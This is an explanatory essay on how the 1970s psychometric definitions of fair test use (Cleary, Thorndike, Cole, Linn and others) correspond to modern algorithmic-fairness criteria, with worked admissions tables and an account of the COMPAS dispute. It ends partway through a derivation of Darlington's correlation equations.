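# Test fairness in the 1970s and machine-learning fairness today: the parallels, and what the histories of both fields have missed

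## Two debates about fair selection, fifty years apart

Test fairness is the study of whether the tests that colleges and employers use to select people are fair to different social groups, such as races or sexes. Algorithmic fairness, also called machine-learning fairness, applies the same question to computer models that learn from past cases to predict who will repay a loan, do well in a job or commit a crime. American psychologists and statisticians worked out most of the formal ideas of test fairness between 1966 and 1976. Computer scientists began studying algorithmic fairness in about 2011, at first mostly without using the earlier work. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) compared the two literatures in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* and found that some modern definitions of fairness were identical to definitions from the 1970s.

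### An admissions example

Suppose a college has 500 applicants for 100 places, the numbers Nancy Cole used for her examples in *Bias in Selection*, an early-1970s report for the testing organization ACT. Every applicant sits an entrance exam marked out of 100, and the mark is the *score*, R. The college wants to know how each applicant would do once enrolled, as measured by first-year grade average. That outcome is the *criterion*, Y, which machine-learning researchers call the target or the label. The college counts an average of 2.0 or better as success. It admits everyone who scores at least 70, which is the *cutoff*, and the resulting yes or no for each applicant is the *decision*, D. The applicant's social *group* is A. Hutchinson and Mitchell use these four letters for both fields, but the older papers vary. Cole, for instance, writes X for the score.

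To turn a score into an expected grade, the college plots the exam scores of earlier students against the grades they went on to earn, and draws the straight line that fits the points best. This is the *regression line*, and its equation is

predicted Y = a + bR

where a is the height at which the line starts and b is its slope. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.025, an applicant who scores 60 has a predicted average of 2.0, and one who scores 80 has a predicted average of 2.5. Real students scatter around the line. Someone who scored 80 and then earned 2.1 fell short of the prediction by 0.4. Misses like that are unavoidable, and over a whole class they cancel out. They need not cancel out within each group, though, and much of the early work on test fairness is about whether one line will do for two groups.

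Suppose the college could see how all 500 applicants would have done, including the 400 it turned away. Each applicant would fall into one of four cells.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) | 100 |
| Rejected | 170 (false negatives) | 230 (true negatives) | 400 |
| Total | 250 | 250 | 500 |

The *base rate* is the share who would succeed, here 250 of 500, or 50%. The *true positive rate* is the share admitted among those who would succeed, here 80 of 250, or 32%. The *false positive rate* is the share admitted among those who would fail, here 20 of 250, or 8%. The *positive predictive value* is the share who would succeed among those admitted, here 80 of 100, or 80%.

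A college can make such a table for each group. If 100 of the applicants belong to a minority and 30 of them would succeed, compared with 220 of the other 400, the base rates are 30% and 55%. Most of the difficulties in both literatures begin with a difference in base rates like this one.

Nobody sees the bottom row of the table, because rejected applicants never get first-year grades. The industrial psychologist Robert Guion recognized a version of this problem in 1966. Employers can observe success only after hiring, so when they choose whom to hire, they have to estimate the chance of success with a statistical model. Cole got around the problem by assuming that scores and criteria follow a two-variable bell curve in each group, with averages, spreads and correlation known from past experience. She then read the share of people in each cell from printed tables.

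### Tests under suspicion, 1964 to 1976

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, including university programs. Title VII barred employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Tests came under suspicion at once, since an employer could use one to turn away most Black candidates without mentioning race. Yet Title VII also allowed employers to use professionally developed ability tests that were not designed, intended or used to discriminate, according to Justia's summary of the later Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The Act did not define a discriminatory test in statistical terms, and psychologists set about developing a definition.

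In the year of the Act, Campbell (1964) had already reviewed research on testing people from outside the majority culture, including how well tests predicted the performance of Black students in integrated and segregated colleges. Campbell wrote the review, *Testing of Culturally Different Groups SAT*, for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organization behind the SAT. Two years later, in *Test Bias*, also published by ETS, Cleary (1966) defined "bias" formally and tested for it. She compared Black and white students at three integrated colleges to see whether predictions of their grades from SAT scores were consistently too high or too low for either group. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, she had to establish students' race from an admissions office, a list kept by the civil rights organization NAACP and class photographs. She found little sign of bias in her sense. In the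 same year, Guion took up hiring and argued that psychologists should bother with formulas because "the fulfillment of ethical responsibility begins with technical competence."

Rival definitions followed quickly. The psychologists Thorndike, Darlington, and Einhorn and Bass published theirs in 1971, and Cole, Linn and Jones added more in 1973. Cole's report compares six models of fair selection, and its method makes plain why the choice between them had consequences. With a fixed number of places, a college that admits more people from one group must admit fewer from the other. If the groups have N₁ and N₂ applicants and the college sets cutoffs c₁ and c₂ for them, then filling N₀ places requires

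N₁ × P₁(R > c₁) + N₂ × P₂(R > c₂) = N₀

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of each group who score above their cutoff. Many pairs of cutoffs satisfy this. A definition of fairness supplies a second equation, and the two together settle where both cutoffs go. So a disagreement about what "fair" means turns directly into a list of different people admitted.

In 1969 the Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized testing. Academic interest in fair selection peaked in March 1976, when the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to it. Petersen and Novick's opening article examined the competing definitions and rejected parity between groups as a workable basis for selection. After that issue, research on quantitative definitions of test fairness largely stopped. Testing researchers kept looking for bias in individual questions, but they had not resolved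 the debate about selection.

### Advertising, then COMPAS

The question returned with online advertising. In August 2010 *The Wall Street Journal* described a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups by their browsing history, location and shopping habits. One group, "White Picket Fences", was for people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. The bank Capital One used the groups to decide which credit card to show a new visitor. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) used this as a motivating case in *Fairness Through Awareness*, because steering minority customers toward worse credit offers is illegal. They proposed that a system should treat people alike if they are alike for the purpose at hand, and showed how to compute the decision rule that best serves the advertiser while meeting that condition.

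Their 2012 computer science conference paper opens with university admission as its example of classification, and a footnote mentions colleges that add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged applicants. Dwork and colleagues looked to philosophy, economics, game theory and law for earlier thinking about fairness, but their account of related work leaves out the research on test bias.

The subject stayed fairly small until May 2016, when the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial product that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly in deciding whether to release people before trial. COMPAS does not take race as an input. According to the article, its maker, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records,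 and kept the calculation secret.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Its reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated any score above the "low" band of 1 to 4 as a prediction of reoffending. They tabulated the four cells by race for the 7,214 people they judged to have two years of follow-up. A "positive" here is unfavorable to the defendant, since it means a higher-risk score.

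| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

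Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, rejected this outright. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company accused the reporters of several technical errors, but it mainly objected that their statistics ignored the different base rates. On what it considered the right statistics, the score was equally accurate for both races. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalyzed the same data and also found no predictive bias by race. In its answer to the company, ProPublica did not dispute that, in each race, about 60% of the people classed as higher risk had gone on to commit new crimes, but it held that the errors still fell unequally on the two races.

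Both sides could be right about the numbers, because they divided the same counts by different totals. The 805 Black defendants in the second row are 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested, which is ProPublica's figure. They are only 37% of the 2,174 who were marked higher risk. The matching share for white defendants marked higher risk is 41%, so with this total the gap shrinks and changes direction. The two totals are easy to confuse. In describing the dispute, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate with the second total, which would make ProPublica's central finding disappear.

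The data also contained a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. This raised the overall rate of reoffending from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%, so the base rates in the table are too high. The error also changes the positive predictive values, which are calculated from people with both outcomes. It barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, each of which is calculated from people with only one outcome, so ProPublica's main comparison still holds.

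Within the year, computer scientists had proved that, except in unusual cases, no imperfect score can satisfy both sides' measures when base rates differ. More definitions followed, and by 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden could list eleven statistical measures of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the COMPAS controversy with jumpstarting the literature. The field now has its own conferences and many techniques for adjusting data, models and decisions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also lists technical standards on bias from the engineering body IEEE and the international standards organization ISO, though it notes that core technical courses at universities still cover fairness too little.

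### How far a test resembles a model

Hutchinson and Mitchell match the two kinds of system part by part. A test question corresponds to a model's *feature*, meaning one of the facts about a person that the model takes in. The answer corresponds to the value of that feature, and the test score to the model's output. The cutoff is what machine-learning researchers call a threshold. The arithmetic can be the same as well. Scoring a test usually means adding up points, perhaps with weights:

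R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

In an exam, each x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the examiners set the weights w, often all to 1. In a simple lending model, the x's might be income, debts and years at an address, and a computer picks the weights that best predict repayment in past data.

A machine-learning model can also be compared to the equation a college uses to predict grades, of which the test is only one part. Colleges seldom use a test alone. Cleary's study, for instance, used high school rank along with SAT scores. An equation that predicts college grades from both is a small model with two features, one of which is a test score. A complaint of bias may then concern the SAT itself or what the college does with it, and the 1970s papers differ on which of these "bias" refers to. *Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* (Cheng, 2026) extends the comparison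 to every stage of testing, from writing the questions to acting on the scores.

The resemblance is weaker in what the scores are meant to measure. Test makers write questions to measure something they can name, such as reading comprehension. They treat it as a *latent variable*, which *FairTree* (2026), a machine-learning paper that borrows a technique from testing, describes as an overall ability estimated from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They can throw out a question that measures it badly. Even before any college has used the test, it makes sense to ask whether it measures reading equally well in two groups. The lending model uses income and years at an address because the lender had them on file and they improved the predictions, not because anyone designed them to measure trustworthiness. Its output need not measure anything beyond the outcome it was trained to predict.

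A test-fairness researcher in 1976 would have found the COMPAS case, which launched the second debate, quite familiar. COMPAS is a questionnaire with named scales, which makes it more like a test than most of the models now discussed in research on algorithmic fairness. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of its 137 items do not enter the risk score because they assess defendants' needs.

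When a definition from 1973 and one from 2016 are the same equation, any theorem about one holds for the other, whatever R stands for. Conclusions about the data, causes and values may not carry over so easily. Grades are an imperfect record of learning, but it is a separate question whether arrests are a tolerable record of crime, and what a fairness measure means if they are not. A gap in error rates also doesn't show what caused it. In *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, Suk (2026) separates detecting a disparity from understanding why it exists, and argues that statistical association cannot explain a disparity even with unlimited data. There are also questions about who is entitled to choose between definitions that admit different people, and how judges and the public respond to the choice. Finally, computer scientists spent several years rebuilding a subject that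 psychologists had built and largely abandoned, and it is not obvious whether reading the old papers would have helped them.

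## The definitions of fairness, old and new

Anyone with the right counts can check most definitions of fairness by hand. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a college, where 50 of the applicants from Group 1 and 80 of those from Group 2 would succeed. In each group, 80% of the applicants who would succeed score above the cutoff on the entrance exam, as do 40% of those who would fail.

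| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, would succeed | 40 | 64 |
| Admitted, would fail | 20 | 8 |
| Rejected, would succeed | 10 | 16 |
| Rejected, would fail | 30 | 12 |
| Total admitted | 60 | 72 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 89% |

The exam works equally well in both groups, in that its true and false positive rates are the same. But a third of the students who get in from Group 1 will fail, compared with a ninth of those from Group 2. The gap comes entirely from the base rates. A larger share of Group 1 would fail if admitted, so more such students get in.

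Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook, boil the modern statistical definitions down to three. *Independence*, or demographic parity, means that the decision is statistically unrelated to group, so that both groups have the same chance of admission:

P₁(D = yes) = P₂(D = yes)

The shares here are 60% and 72%, so independence fails.

*Separation*, or equalized odds, means that the decision is unrelated to group among people with the same outcome:

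P₁(D = yes given success) = P₂(D = yes given success)

P₁(D = yes given failure) = P₂(D = yes given failure)

The example satisfies both lines. A college that satisfies only the line about success has *equality of opportunity*.

*Sufficiency* swaps the roles of decision and outcome. Among people who got the same decision, the outcome is unrelated to group:

P₁(success given D = yes) = P₂(success given D = yes)

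P₁(success given D = no) = P₂(success given D = no)

The line about admitted people, taken alone, is *predictive parity*, and it fails here because the rates are 67% and 89%. The line about rejected people also fails, because 25% of rejected applicants from Group 1 would have succeeded, compared with 57% from Group 2.

All three definitions can also apply to the score R instead of the decision D. A score can meet a definition even when the decisions based on it do not. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica complained that error rates differed by race, which violates separation, while COMPAS's developer relied on predictive parity.

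Barocas and his co-authors think that none of the three criteria is enough to show that a procedure is fair, since each allows blatantly unfair ones. Independence is the easiest to abuse. A college could satisfy it by reading Group 2's exams carefully and drawing the same number of students from Group 1 by lottery.

### Seven older rules

Between 1966 and 1973, testing researchers wrote down at least seven rules of this kind. In the table, c is the cutoff, which may differ between groups, and y* is the pass mark on the criterion, such as a grade average of 2.0.

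| Rule | What must be equal across groups | Closest modern definition | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guion (1966) | Chance of being hired, among people with the same chance of success | Individual fairness | A resemblance |
| Cleary (1966) | Average Y at every score r | Sufficiency, calibration | Holds under conditions |
| Einhorn and Bass (1971) | P(Y ≥ y* given R = c) | Sufficiency | Only at the cutoff |
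| Thorndike (1971) | P(R ≥ c) ÷ P(Y ≥ y*) | None | Fails |
| Cole (1972) | P(R ≥ c given Y ≥ y*) | Equality of opportunity | Exact |
| Linn (1973) | P(Y ≥ y* given R ≥ c) | Predictive parity | Exact |
| Jones (1973) | Nothing: each group's share of the top n by score must equal its share of the top n by outcome | None | Fails |

The table omits independence because testing researchers mostly raised it only to reject it. In the doctoral dissertation *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection*, Su (1976) describes equal average scores as a frequently accepted definition of a fair test, then rejects it on the grounds that almost any two groups differ on almost any variable. The selection rule closest to independence was what Cole called the *quota model*, which fixes each group's share of the places in advance. If those shares match each group's share of the applicants, the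 result is demographic parity.

### Cleary's regression lines

Cleary wanted to find out whether the SAT was a valid predictor of grades for Black students at integrated colleges. Earlier studies had found that it predicted grades at Black colleges about as well as it did for white students elsewhere. But in 1963 Clark and Plotkin, who had studied Black students who applied for scholarship help to enter integrated colleges between 1952 and 1956, suggested that it might not be a valid predictor for them. Cleary saw two weaknesses in this work. The students with complete records were a highly selected group, whose scores varied too little to predict much. They had also attended colleges of very different difficulty, and Clark and Plotkin had treated a given grade as the same at every college.

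So she compared Black and white students within the same college. Finding colleges was hard, because administrators and faculty tended to overestimate how many Black students they had, and some colleges turned out to have too few to analyze. She ended up with three, including a state-supported college in the East with about 5,000 male students. There, two people independently judged students' race from photographs, and a third settled disagreements. Their judgments differed from the NAACP's list for only six students.

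At this college she drew three samples: all the Black students, a set of white students matched to them by curriculum and class, and a random set of white students. She included the matched set in case the two races took different courses, since grades in engineering and education may not be comparable. The second college, also in the East, had about 10,000 full-time students, and the third was in the Southwest.

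For each college Cleary then tested whether the regression lines of Black and white students differed by more than chance would explain, using SAT scores and, where she had it, high school rank. A shared line means that, at every score r, the average grade is the same in both groups:

average Y given R = r in Group 1 = average Y given R = r in Group 2 = a + br

If the lines differ and the college uses a single one for everybody, its predictions will be consistently too low for some group. Cleary thought people meant this when they called a test unfair. She found no significant difference between the lines at the two eastern colleges. At the southwestern college they did differ significantly, but the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so she called the SAT there slightly biased in their favor. Three colleges could not represent the whole country, so the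 study supports no general conclusion about the SAT.

The modern idea closest to Cleary's is *calibration*. A model that gives out probabilities is calibrated if, in every group, people with a predicted probability r succeed at the rate r:

P₁(success given R = r) = P₂(success given R = r) = r

When a calibrated model gives defendants a 70% chance of rearrest, police rearrest 70% of the Black defendants and 70% of the white ones. Calibration does not apply directly to an SAT score, because the score is not a probability. But the college uses the score to predict a student's grade, and Cleary's condition is the equivalent of calibration for those predictions. It requires them to be right on average in each group.

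Calibration also implies sufficiency of the score. If everyone with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success whatever their group, knowing the group adds nothing to the prediction. The implication is weaker for grades, because sufficiency requires people with the same score to have the same distribution of grades in both groups, while Cleary compared only the averages. Hutchinson and Mitchell treat sufficiency and Cleary's criterion as equivalent when scores and grades follow a two-variable bell curve. That condition is not quite enough, because two groups can each follow a bell curve and share a regression line while one group's grades scatter much more widely around it. Sufficiency then fails even though Cleary would find no bias. This problem doesn't arise for a yes-or-no outcome such as rearrest, because the average is the share of yeses, which determines the whole distribution.

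### Guion's principle and Einhorn and Bass's cutoff

Guion's definition concerns hiring. An employer discriminates unfairly if two people who are equally likely to do well in a job do not have the same chance of getting it. He stated it as an ethical principle about people, with no mention of averages over groups, and for that reason it looks like the modern idea of *individual fairness*. Dwork and colleagues, who proposed that idea, require that the difference between two people's chances of a favorable decision be no greater than the difference between the people themselves:

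|P(D = yes for person i) − P(D = yes for person j)| ≤ distance between i and j

The hard part of applying individual fairness is defining the distance between people, such as how alike two loan applicants are for the purposes of a loan. Dwork and colleagues leave that to experts in the field, while Guion uses each person's chance of success. Hutchinson and Mitchell therefore call his definition a special case of individual fairness, on the assumption that one can meaningfully reason about an individual's chance of success.

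Even with that assumption, the two conditions differ when an employer uses a cutoff. Guion's condition doesn't cover people whose chances of success are close but unequal, so an employer who hires everyone with at least a 70% chance and nobody with 69% meets it. The same employer violates individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues define it, because two nearly identical candidates get opposite answers. To satisfy that definition, the employer would have to let the odds of a job offer rise gradually with the chance of success, which means making some decisions partly by lot. Guion's condition is also easier to meet by accident, since hiring by pure lottery would meet it.

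Einhorn and Bass turned the principle into a procedure in 1971. They noticed the point about scatter. Suppose the college from the previous section predicts grades with the line

predicted Y = 0.5 + 0.025R

in both groups, and wants every student it admits to have at least a 70% chance of reaching 2.0. In a bell curve, about 70% of cases lie above a point half a standard deviation below the middle. So the prediction must exceed 2.0 by about half the typical size of its errors, which statisticians call the standard error of estimate. If the errors are about 0.4 in Group 1, the predicted grade has to be 2.2, and the cutoff is a score of 68. If they are about 0.8 in Group 2, the predicted grade has to be 2.4, and the cutoff is 76. Cleary would find no bias in this exam, and a college that used the same cutoff for both groups would still be taking larger risks on Group 2.

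Cole named this the *employer's model*, because the employer gets to choose the level of risk. She disliked what it does to a group for which the test predicts badly. One might expect a college to lower its cutoff when a test is unreliable for some applicants, since a low score is then weaker evidence against them. Here the cutoff goes up, from 68 to 76. (It would go down if the college were content with chances below 50%, but selective colleges and employers rarely are.)

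The employer's model does have an advantage for the selector. Su showed that, for a given number of places, it produces the fewest total mistakes, counting both people wrongly admitted and people wrongly rejected. Cole applied Cleary's definition to selection by filling the places with the people who had the highest predicted grades in each group, which gives the best average grade. When prediction errors are the same size in both groups, the two procedures select the same people.

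### Thorndike's ratio

Thorndike objected that a procedure can be fair to every individual in Cleary's sense and still be unfair to a group. In one of Cole's imaginary colleges, for example, the minority averages one standard deviation lower than the majority on the exam but only half a standard deviation lower in grades. The exam correlates 0.5 with grades in both groups, and one regression line fits everyone. About 31% of the minority and 50% of the majority would reach the pass mark for grades, so minority applicants are about three-fifths as likely to succeed. With a single exam cutoff, the college admits 4% of the minority and 24% of the majority, so minority applicants are less than one-fifth as likely to get in.

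Nothing has gone wrong with the arithmetic. An imperfect exam can have a wider gap between groups than the grades it predicts, and a high cutoff magnifies the gap further. Thorndike thought that the shares admitted should instead follow the shares who would succeed. In terms of the four cells, the ratio

(true positives + false positives) ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

should be the same in each group. That is the number admitted divided by the number who would succeed. For the two groups at the start of this section, the ratios are 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2 and 72 ÷ 80 = 0.9, so Thorndike's rule fails. To satisfy it with the same 132 places, the college would have to admit about 51 people from Group 1 and 81 from Group 2. In that example it is the group with the higher base rate that gains.

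The ratio has no standard name in machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell found only loosely related ideas, such as methods that make the share of positive predictions match a target share. It may not have caught on partly because it does not involve the accuracy of the test. A lottery for 50 places in Group 1 and another for 80 places in Group 2 would satisfy Thorndike's rule exactly. *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness* (Lewis, 1979), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration's training program for air traffic controllers, pointed out that a selector could follow the rule and still take people with very different chances of success from the two groups. The group with the lower chances would then drop out of training at a higher rate.

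Jones's rules are similar but compare two rankings of all the applicants, one by score and one by how well they would actually do. If members of a group make up 15 of the top 50 by score and 20 of the top 50 by outcome, the test is unfair to that group "at position 50". Jones's general standard requires these two counts to match at every position. He also gave a much weaker condition, which he called mean-fair, that requires only that a group's average predicted outcome equal its average actual outcome. A test can meet this condition even if its predictions are too high for the group's weak members and too low for its strong ones.

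If the number of places equals the number of people who would succeed, and everyone faces the same cutoff, then fairness at the cutoff, in Jones's sense, means admitting as many people from each group as would succeed, so Thorndike's ratio is 1 in every group. Computer scientists have developed fairness constraints for rankings, such as a minimum number of women on the first page of search results, and Hutchinson and Mitchell see these as conceptually similar to Jones's rules. But such constraints are usually set from outside, whereas Jones took his targets from the outcomes.

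### Cole's equal opportunity and Linn's alternative

Cleary predicted outcomes from scores. Thorndike mentioned, almost as an aside, that there is a second line, which runs the other way and estimates people's scores from their outcomes. Cole's rule starts from this reversed point of view. Take the people who would succeed if the college let them in, and look back at what chance each of them had:

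P₁(R ≥ c₁ given Y ≥ y*) = P₂(R ≥ c₂ given Y ≥ y*)

Cole named this the *equal opportunity model* in 1972, in ACT Research Report 51. Hardt, Price and Srebro published exactly the same condition in 2016 as "equality of opportunity".

Cole's reasons were partly about who should suffer the consequences of a bad test. A capable applicant from a group for which the test predicts poorly has done nothing wrong, and will "rightly blame the institution for its failure to find a good predictor". Under the regression and employer's models, a college with a poor test for minority applicants admits fewer of them. Under Cole's rule it has to admit more, because it must lower the cutoff to give capable minority applicants the same chance as capable majority applicants. That gives the college a reason to look for a better test, and Cole was willing to let it use different tests for different groups.

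Linn described the opposite condition a year later. He considered the people whom the college admits and compared how many succeed:

P₁(Y ≥ y* given R ≥ c₁) = P₂(Y ≥ y* given R ≥ c₂)

This rule also has an exact modern match, which Chouldechova called predictive parity in 2017. Linn presented it as one of several possibilities without advocating it, and according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, he seems to have been mistaken in crediting it to Guion and to Einhorn and Bass. Lewis also credited it to Einhorn and Bass, and credited Cole's rule to Darlington, so the formulas in the older papers are a more reliable way to identify a rule than the names attached to them.

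Linn's rule and Einhorn and Bass's are easy to confuse because both concern the success of the people selected. Einhorn and Bass looked only at people at the cutoff, while Linn looked at everyone above it. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. In one group, most borrowers are just above the line, and 75% repay. In the other, many are nearly certain to repay, and 90% do. The bank has applied the same standard to everybody, as Einhorn and Bass would require, but it fails Linn's test badly. Economists and computer scientists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. It is a reason to be careful about using predictive parity as evidence of discrimination, since parity can fail when the decision-maker has held everyone to the same standard and can hold when the standards differ.

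Thorndike's ratio equals the true positive rate divided by the positive predictive value. In the example, the ratios are 0.80 ÷ 0.67 = 1.2 and 0.80 ÷ 0.89 = 0.9. So a procedure that satisfies both Cole's and Linn's definitions also satisfies Thorndike's, but one that satisfies only one of them cannot. According to Lewis, Thorndike's definition is fair to applicants, Cole's to the people who would succeed, and Linn's to the people who get the job.

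Cole's condition covers only applicants who would succeed, and Linn's covers only those the college accepts, so each uses two of the four cells. In 1976 Petersen and Novick added the counterpart of Cole's condition for applicants who would fail, and the counterpart of Linn's for applicants the college rejects. Cole's condition and its counterpart together are the modern definition of separation, and Linn's and its counterpart are the modern definition of sufficiency.

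All of these ratios are noisy when the minority group is small. Lewis drew 100 simulated samples of 1,000 people, randomly labeled 100 people in each sample as the minority, and computed the three ratios for both groups. The ratios for the minority and the majority differed by as much as 20% through chance alone. The noise would be worse for the many employers who have only a few dozen minority applicants.

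### Five imaginary colleges

Cole invented five colleges, cases A to E, to check whether the rules usually lead to the same admissions. Each college has 500 applicants for 100 places, and 100 of the applicants belong to the minority, so their proportional share is 20 places. Su lists each rule's cutoffs in standard deviations, and the number of minority applicants admitted follows from the bell curve. The column for Cleary assumes a separate regression line for each group. The column for Darlington uses a rule of his that openly favors the minority, here by subtracting half a standard deviation from majority applicants' grades.

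| Case | Would succeed: minority, majority | Correlation of exam and grades: minority, majority | Cleary | Einhorn and Bass | Thorndike | Cole | Darlington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 50% | 0.5, 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 46 |
| B | 31%, 50% | 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| C | 50%, 50% | 0.2, 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 27 | 41 |
| D | 16%, 50% | 0.4, 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 17 | 5 |
| E | 16%, 50% | 0.6, 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 3 |

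In Case A, the situation that critics of testing most feared, the minority scores one standard deviation lower on the exam but does just as well in college. Under every rule except Darlington's, the college lowers the minority's cutoff by one standard deviation and takes 20% of each group. Cole noted that this situation was very rare in the available studies of racial minorities. The other four cases were the common ones, and the rules give different answers for them.

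Case B is the college from the discussion of Thorndike, where one regression line fits everyone. The exam is unbiased by Cleary's definition, yet the college should admit 4, 13, 16 or 20 minority students, depending on the definition of fairness.

In case C, the exam is nearly useless for predicting the grades of minority applicants, although half of them would succeed, as in the majority. With a correlation of 0.2, even a very high score hardly raises a minority applicant's predicted grade above the average, so hardly any can compete with high-scoring majority applicants, whose scores predict grades better. Cleary's rule admits one minority applicant, while Cole's admits 27, which is more than a proportional share.

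In case D the rules that maximize success admit nobody from the minority, although 16 of the 100 applicants could succeed. Cole's rule admits 17, more than three times as many as Darlington's explicit preference. Whether Cole's rule favors the minority depends on the data. She also ran each case with the two groups' figures swapped. In the reversed case D, where the minority is the stronger group, Cleary's rule gives the minority 74 of the 100 places and Cole's gives it only 24.

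Cole argued that colleges would lose little by using her rule. Switching to it from the employer's model lowers the share of all admitted students who would succeed from 88% to 81% in case C and from 81% to 75% in case D, and changes it less in the other cases. But those averages combine both groups, and at least 73 of the 100 students come from the majority. In case C, about 60% of the minority students admitted under Cole's rule would succeed, compared with about 90% of the majority students. In case D, according to Su's calculations, the last minority applicant admitted has a 25% chance of success, and the last majority applicant has a 73% chance. Guion would have called this difference unfair discrimination against the majority.

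The cases show how much of the disagreement comes from the quality of the test, not that Cole's rule is right. With a perfect predictor, everyone who would succeed scores above everyone who would fail. If the college also had enough places for everyone who would succeed, the rules in Cole's comparison that do not favor a group would all admit the same people.

### Is the test unfair, or the way a college uses it?

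Cleary wrote of a biased *test*. Cole, Linn and Thorndike defined fairness by how a college uses the results, and Thorndike said outright that the right subject was "fair use of the test scores, rather than … the scores themselves". Suppose the college in case B uses one cutoff for everyone. A minority applicant who would succeed then has about a 10% chance of getting in, and a majority applicant who would succeed has about a 37% chance. If the college lowers the minority's cutoff and raises the majority's slightly, both chances become 32%. This change makes the college fair by Cole's definition, but the exam is the same, so Cleary's verdict on it would be too.

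Hutchinson and Mitchell connect the difference to where people worked. Cleary was at ETS, and a company that writes an exam for hundreds of colleges cannot know who will apply to each one or how many places it will have. It can only try to make the scores mean the same thing for everyone. That explains Cleary's interest in the test, but workplace can't fully explain the difference, because Cole wrote her report for ACT, which also sold an entrance exam. She addressed it to practitioners who had to select people, and took the exam as given.

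The boundary is also less sharp than it looks. If the regression lines for two groups differ, a college can predict each group's grades from its own line instead of a common one. The predictions then have no consistent error in either group, even though the test is unchanged. This is why Cole could list Cleary's definition among her selection procedures. A test that is biased by Cleary's definition might equally be an unbiased test that the college uses with the wrong equation.

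Machine learning has the same division, between a model and the threshold that turns its scores into decisions. Calibration is a property of the model, because its definition does not involve a threshold. A bank can change the score it requires for a loan without changing the model's calibration. Equality of opportunity and predictive parity usually describe decisions, and they can hold at one threshold and fail at another. Separation can describe either scores or decisions. If the scores satisfy it, the two groups have the same error rates at every threshold they share, but if only the decisions satisfy it, moving the threshold may break it.

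This is easy to overlook when a researcher trains a classifier and tests its fairness at a default threshold, such as a predicted probability of 0.5. A hospital or court that buys the model may well choose a different threshold, since a missed illness and an unnecessary jailing do different kinds of harm, and the researcher's results may not apply there. Hutchinson and Mitchell complained in 2019 that work on machine-learning fairness had left the distinction between a model and its use largely implicit, or missed it.

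The COMPAS error rates that ProPublica published, for example, depend on both the score and the cutoff its reporters chose, between 4 and 5. A judge who worried only about defendants with a 9 or a 10 would have wrongly flagged fewer people of both races and missed more future offenders, and the gap between the races would have been a different size. Calibration can be checked without choosing a cutoff, which suited the company behind COMPAS because it sold one instrument to many users, roughly as ETS had. Defendants, like Cole's applicants, are affected by the decision, which depends on the cutoff as well as the score.

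## Proofs that the definitions conflict

Cole's imaginary colleges showed that rival rules can admit very different people, but five examples cannot rule out a better exam that would satisfy all the rules at once. Darlington had already ruled this out in 1971. In *Another Look at "Cultural Fairness"*, he rewrote Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions as equations about correlations so that they could be compared, and proved that the equations contradict each other.

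### Darlington's four equations

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. To correlate anything with group, Darlington needed a number for it, so let A be 0 for minority applicants and 1 for majority applicants. Then corr(A,R) reflects the gap between the groups' average exam scores, corr(A,Y) reflects the gap between their average grades, and corr(R,Y) says how well the exam predicts grades. The algebra is simplest with every quantity in standard deviations above or below its average. The regression line is then

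predicted Y = corr(R,Y) × R

and the error for each student is Y − corr(R,Y) × R.

If the exam is unbiased in Cleary's sense, the errors average zero in each group, so they have no correlation with A. In these units, the correlation of two quantities is the average of their product. The average product of A and the error therefore has to be zero:

corr(A,Y) − corr(R,Y) × corr(A,R) = 0

which rearranges to

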